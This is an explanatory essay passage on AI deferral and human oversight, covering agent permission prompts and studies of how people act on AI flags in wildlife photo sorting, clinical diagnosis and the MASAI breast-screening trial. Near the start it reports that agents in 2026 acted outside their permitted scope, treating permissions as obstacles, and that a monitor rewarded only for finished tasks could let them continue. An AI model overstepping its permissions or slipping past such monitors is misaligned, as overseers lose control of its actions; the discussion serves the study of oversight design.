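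Asking for approval before irreversible actions should cause few interruptions if such actions are rare, and in ordinary use they seem to be. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most actions in Anthropic's study were low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction, such as sending messages to outside recipients, were irreversible. If one action in 200 is irreversible, an agent that takes 100 actions per task would need approval about once every two tasks.

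It is hard to decide which actions should require permission. By default, Claude Code needs permission to run shell commands, edit files or read files outside the folder it started in, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry. "Shell commands" covers both listing the contents of a folder and erasing it, so a rule for the whole class interrupts the user for many harmless actions. That may be one reason experienced users turn on automatic approval, which also removes the protection against dangerous commands. Narrower classes would produce fewer requests, but developers would have to foresee which commands are dangerous, and some actions are harmful only in combination. For example, reading a confidential file is reversible, but the agent can then copy its contents into a public page.

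Limits on an agent and estimates of its uncertainty guard against different failures, so a system can use both. Lin and colleagues suggest that a coarse but reliable limit can cap the worst harm when the agent's confidence is inaccurate. Within that limit, a monitor trained on the outcomes of past interventions can determine when a question is worth the interruption.

In 2026, agents acted outside their permitted scope without asking anyone. Better estimates of their chances of success would probably not have stopped them, because an agent can be correctly confident that a forbidden action will work. A score for ambiguous instructions could help if the agent misunderstood its permissions, but not if it understood them and treated them as an obstacle to the task. The intervention advantage would reflect the harm only if the developer had included it in *U*. If *U* rewards only finished tasks,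 a monitor trained on it could learn to let the agent continue. Software that the agent can't change has to enforce these permissions, and it has to cover the routes the agent might find as well as those the developer expected.

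## What do people do with the cases a model flags, and with those it does not?

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of deferral from records of decisions people made without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, point out that such estimates assume people who are told the AI has declined to answer will decide as they would without it. Using a person's average accuracy also assumes that the deferred cases are no harder for that person than the rest, and both assumptions can be wrong.

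### The deferred cases are the hard ones

Suppose a model receives 1,000 cases and answers 800 of them itself, with a 3% error rate. It defers the other 200, on which it would have been right 60% of the time. The person who takes them is right on 90% of all cases, so the developer expects her to make 20 errors on the 200. But many of the cases that are hard for the model are hard for her too, so she is right on only 65% of the 200 and makes 70 errors.

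| Who decides | Errors on the 800 | Errors on the 200 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24 | 80 | 104 |
| Person alone | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Both, as the developer expects | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Both, as it turns out | 24 | 70 | 94 |

The system's error rate is 9.4%, more than twice the expected 4.4% and barely below the person's own 10%. She reviews 20 cases for each error she prevents, while the developer had planned on about three. The arrangement may still be worthwhile, because she doesn't have to review the other 800 cases. But if her accuracy on the deferred cases were below 60%, there would be fewer errors if the model decided them instead.

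*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied the real task of sorting photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti into those that contain an animal and those that are empty. Over the whole collection, an AI classifier was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. The system deferred the 1% of photographs on which the classifier's score was least reliable, and on those the classifier was right 57.7% of the time.

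The researchers then showed 80 of the deferred photographs to 198 paid participants. With no message about the AI, the participants were right 58.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Comparing this with the volunteers' 96.1% exaggerates the drop, because the participants were different people and the researchers had chosen the 80 photographs so that the classifier was right on exactly half. But the participants also did worse on the photographs the classifier got wrong. When they could not see its prediction, they were right on 50.5% of those photographs and on 66.3% of the ones it had classified correctly.

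### What a deferral message changes

Bondi and colleagues also varied what participants saw next to each photograph: whether the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, both or neither. The participants did not know that the AI had deferred on every photograph. The figures in the last column are approximate because they come from the researchers' reported averages.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
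|---|---|---|
| No word about deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think that participants took the message to mean the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, because the harm from wrong predictions outweighed the benefit from right ones. When participants saw only the prediction, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points on the photographs the classifier had got wrong and rose by 5.1 points on the others. Where the classifier was right, people already tended to agree with it, so its predictions could improve their answers less.

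If those two effects held elsewhere, showing the prediction would help only when the classifier was right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. A system that defers its least certain cases will often be less accurate than that on those cases, as this one was at 57.7%.

Clinicians responded less well to a deferral message. Jabbour and colleagues gave 259 of them written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure (shortness of breath). Its three common causes, pneumonia, heart failure and the lung disease COPD, need different treatments and can occur in any combination. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with an AI that scored how likely each cause was. About half saw all the scores, including the wrong ones. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong score and, to imitate an imperfect system, a few right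 ones.

The table covers only the decisions on which the system would have abstained.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI abstained | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Overall accuracy, at 55%, was not significantly below the 62% that clinicians reached without AI, but the rise in missed treatments was significant. Missed treatments may be the worse error, since Jabbour and colleagues cite evidence that undertreating these patients can do more harm than overtreating them.

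A warning in the instructions did not prevent the effect, even though the clinicians had ticked a box to confirm that an abstention gave no opinion either way. They may still have taken a blank as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or the conditions with a visible score may have come to mind more easily. Either explanation would fit the better result in the Serengeti, where the message covered the whole decision and no other score appeared beside it. A language model that flags one claim in a paragraph, or one field in a form, is closer to the clinical case.

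Previous experience may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, abstention raised the rate of missed treatments by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among the other 181. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference, so the difference is only a hint that people can learn to read abstentions correctly. The flag in this study was also better than a real one would be, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide.

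In the worked example, a 7-point drop like the clinicians' would lower the person's accuracy on the deferred cases from 65% to 58%. The system would then make 108 errors, more than the model or the person would make alone.

### How people read words of doubt

A flag can also be a phrase in the answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a language model's answer, depending on its opening words.

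| Opening of the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, as they would be with 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences may be due to chance. But "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which a developer could easily treat as the same level of confidence, are 32 points apart.

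People also rarely relied on answers that openly expressed doubt. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 answers and users can't tell which ones. If it begins each answer with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", they rely on 4 and set aside about 67 right answers. If it begins with "I'm completely sure it's", they rely on 92 and accept about 28 wrong ones. When the model is right more often than not, an honest "I'm not sure" can therefore lead users to discard many useful answers, unless they are willing to look up the answer themselves.

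Matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence does help. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which found people's confidence in the answers worse calibrated than the models' own, also tested explanations in different styles. When the style for each answer followed the model's confidence in it, people's confidence was better calibrated than with ordinary explanations and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This held for all three models, though people's confidence was still generally less well calibrated than the models'. The result comes from applying the rule afterwards to judgements already collected, so the participants were not using a system that worked this way. The method would also give confident wording to a wrong answer if the model was confident in it.

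### What people make of a missing flag

People relied on the phrase "I would answer it's", which expresses neither doubt nor certainty, as often as on "I'm fairly sure it's". They seem to treat a plain answer as a fairly confident one.

People who know that a system flags its errors well are partly right to trust its unflagged answers more. In the worked example, the model is right on 89.6% of all cases but on 97% of those it does not flag. The danger is that 24 confident errors get past the threshold without a warning, and a user who has got used to warnings has less reason to look for them.

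In both experiments on deferral, people were less accurate when they saw unmarked wrong answers from the AI. In the Serengeti study, participants who saw a wrong prediction and no mention of deferral were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 50.6% under the other messages. The clinicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 50% when they saw the AI's mostly wrong scores.

Neither experiment shows whether flagging some cases makes people more likely to accept wrong answers on the cases left unflagged. To find out, researchers would need to show the same unflagged wrong answer to two groups, one using a system that flags some of its other answers and one using a system that never flags any. If the first group accepted the wrong answer more often, the missing flag would be falsely reassuring them. Every participant in the Serengeti study saw a mixture of messages, so there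 was no group without flags. Jabbour and colleagues' abstaining system withheld every wrong score, so the clinicians had no unflagged errors to catch or miss.

### A trial of AI triage in breast screening

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a flagging system in ordinary practice, with 105,934 women in the Swedish national screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The trial randomly assigned about half of the women to this procedure and the rest to one in which AI determined how many radiologists would read the scan.

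*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes breast screening in which a commercial system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to turn on the marks only after reading the scan. If the software failed to process a scan, two radiologists read it as usual.

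In the trial reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, only radiologists with more than two years of experience in breast imaging could read scans alone. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read, so that the better readers did not all end up in one group.

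The system saves work because most cancers are among the few scans with a score of 10. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had that score. The second radiologist therefore reads about a tenth of the scans but sees nearly nine tenths of the cancers that screening normally finds.

The table combines Hernström and colleagues' 2025 results with the count of interval cancers in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

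| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms. The evidence on missed cancers is weaker. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the final analysis, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18).

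The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval is 18%, so they narrowly met that condition. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases". Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, either. In the studies that Lång and colleagues review, about 20% to 30% had already shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan.

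Screening found 80.5% of all known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, but part of that difference may be misleading. Screening and interval cancers together came to 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Chance may explain some of the gap, but the standard group probably also contained cancers that nobody had found after two years. If those turn up at a later screening, AI brought the diagnosis forward, but if some would never have caused harm, AI led to unnecessary treatment. Only longer follow-up can settle this, though the types of cancer favour the first explanation. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade early cancers than the standard group.

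#### The scans with low scores

A radiologist who saw a score of 2 before opening a scan may have looked at it less carefully. The trial can't isolate this effect, because the two groups differed in the number of readers, the visible scores and the marks. It does show that the whole arrangement, including any loss of attention, did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than the agreed margin.

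The score is much worse at flagging cancers that radiologists miss than those they find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* retrospectively compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure barely changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. More than half of the interval cancers therefore scored 9 or lower, and under the MASAI procedure a single radiologist would have read those scans.

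#### Why it worked

In MASAI, a radiologist read every scan, and the AI's score determined only whether a second radiologist read it too. When the AI wrongly gave a scan a low score, one radiologist read it instead of two. Having a radiologist read every scan limited how much work the AI could save. CoDoC, which can accept an AI's reading without consulting a clinician, saved more work, but only in tests on past data.

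The task was also narrow. Radiologists made the same decision about each scan, whether to recall the woman, and all the scans came from one type of machine. A score of 10 meant about the same thing every day, so radiologists could learn what to expect from it. A chatbot's users ask about anything, and "fairly sure" may mean something different for history than for tax law.

Finally, the researchers learned from pathology reports which recalled women had cancer, and from the cancer registry which women had cancer even though their scans had looked clear. They could therefore count errors among the unflagged cases as well as the flagged ones. If an unflagged answer from a chatbot is wrong, the person who relies on it may never find out, and the developer may not either.

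The result may not carry over to other programmes. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the researchers acknowledge the trial was limited to one country, one type of machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. An economic analysis was still under way, and Gommers said the study does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use the method, according to Lund University. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England is starting a larger trial, a £10 million programme with nearly 700,000 women over three years.

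### A pilot with a language model

Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tried deferral with a language model that reads written reports of lower-back MRI scans. The model decides whether a report describes each of three kinds of narrowing at each of six levels of the spine. The system deferred the 30 decisions it was least certain about, out of 540 in the test set (about 5%), to 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds who did not specialise in the spine.

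For each deferred case, the system could offer guidance that gave the model's estimated probability and its main reasons for and against the diagnosis. Participants answered first. If their answer matched the model's, they went on to the next case. Otherwise they saw the guidance and could change their answer.

All 20 participants were more accurate with the guidance, and on average they did better than both the model alone and people without guidance. Their willingness to change an answer also depended on whether the model was right, so they were not simply accepting its answers. In the Serengeti study, by contrast, seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy. The results may differ because participants in the pilot had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's. The MASAI radiologists similarly read each scan before turning on the marks. But the pilot also gave reasons and a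 second chance to think, and Strong and colleagues did not test these features separately.

The procedure can't catch errors that the person and the model share, because participants saw guidance only when they disagreed with the model. The Serengeti participants tended to be wrong on the same photographs as the classifier, which suggests that shared errors may be common among the cases a model defers.

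The larger difference from MASAI is that, in the proposed system, the model makes the other 510 decisions alone and nobody reads those reports again. Strong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on these decisions against existing labels, but did not include them in the pilot. About 95% of all labels are negative, so a model could miss many of the patients with a narrowing and still be right nearly all the time. A trial comparable to MASAI would give the system to specialists in their ordinary work, have someone read every report at least once, and follow the patients long enough to find the diagnoses the model missed.
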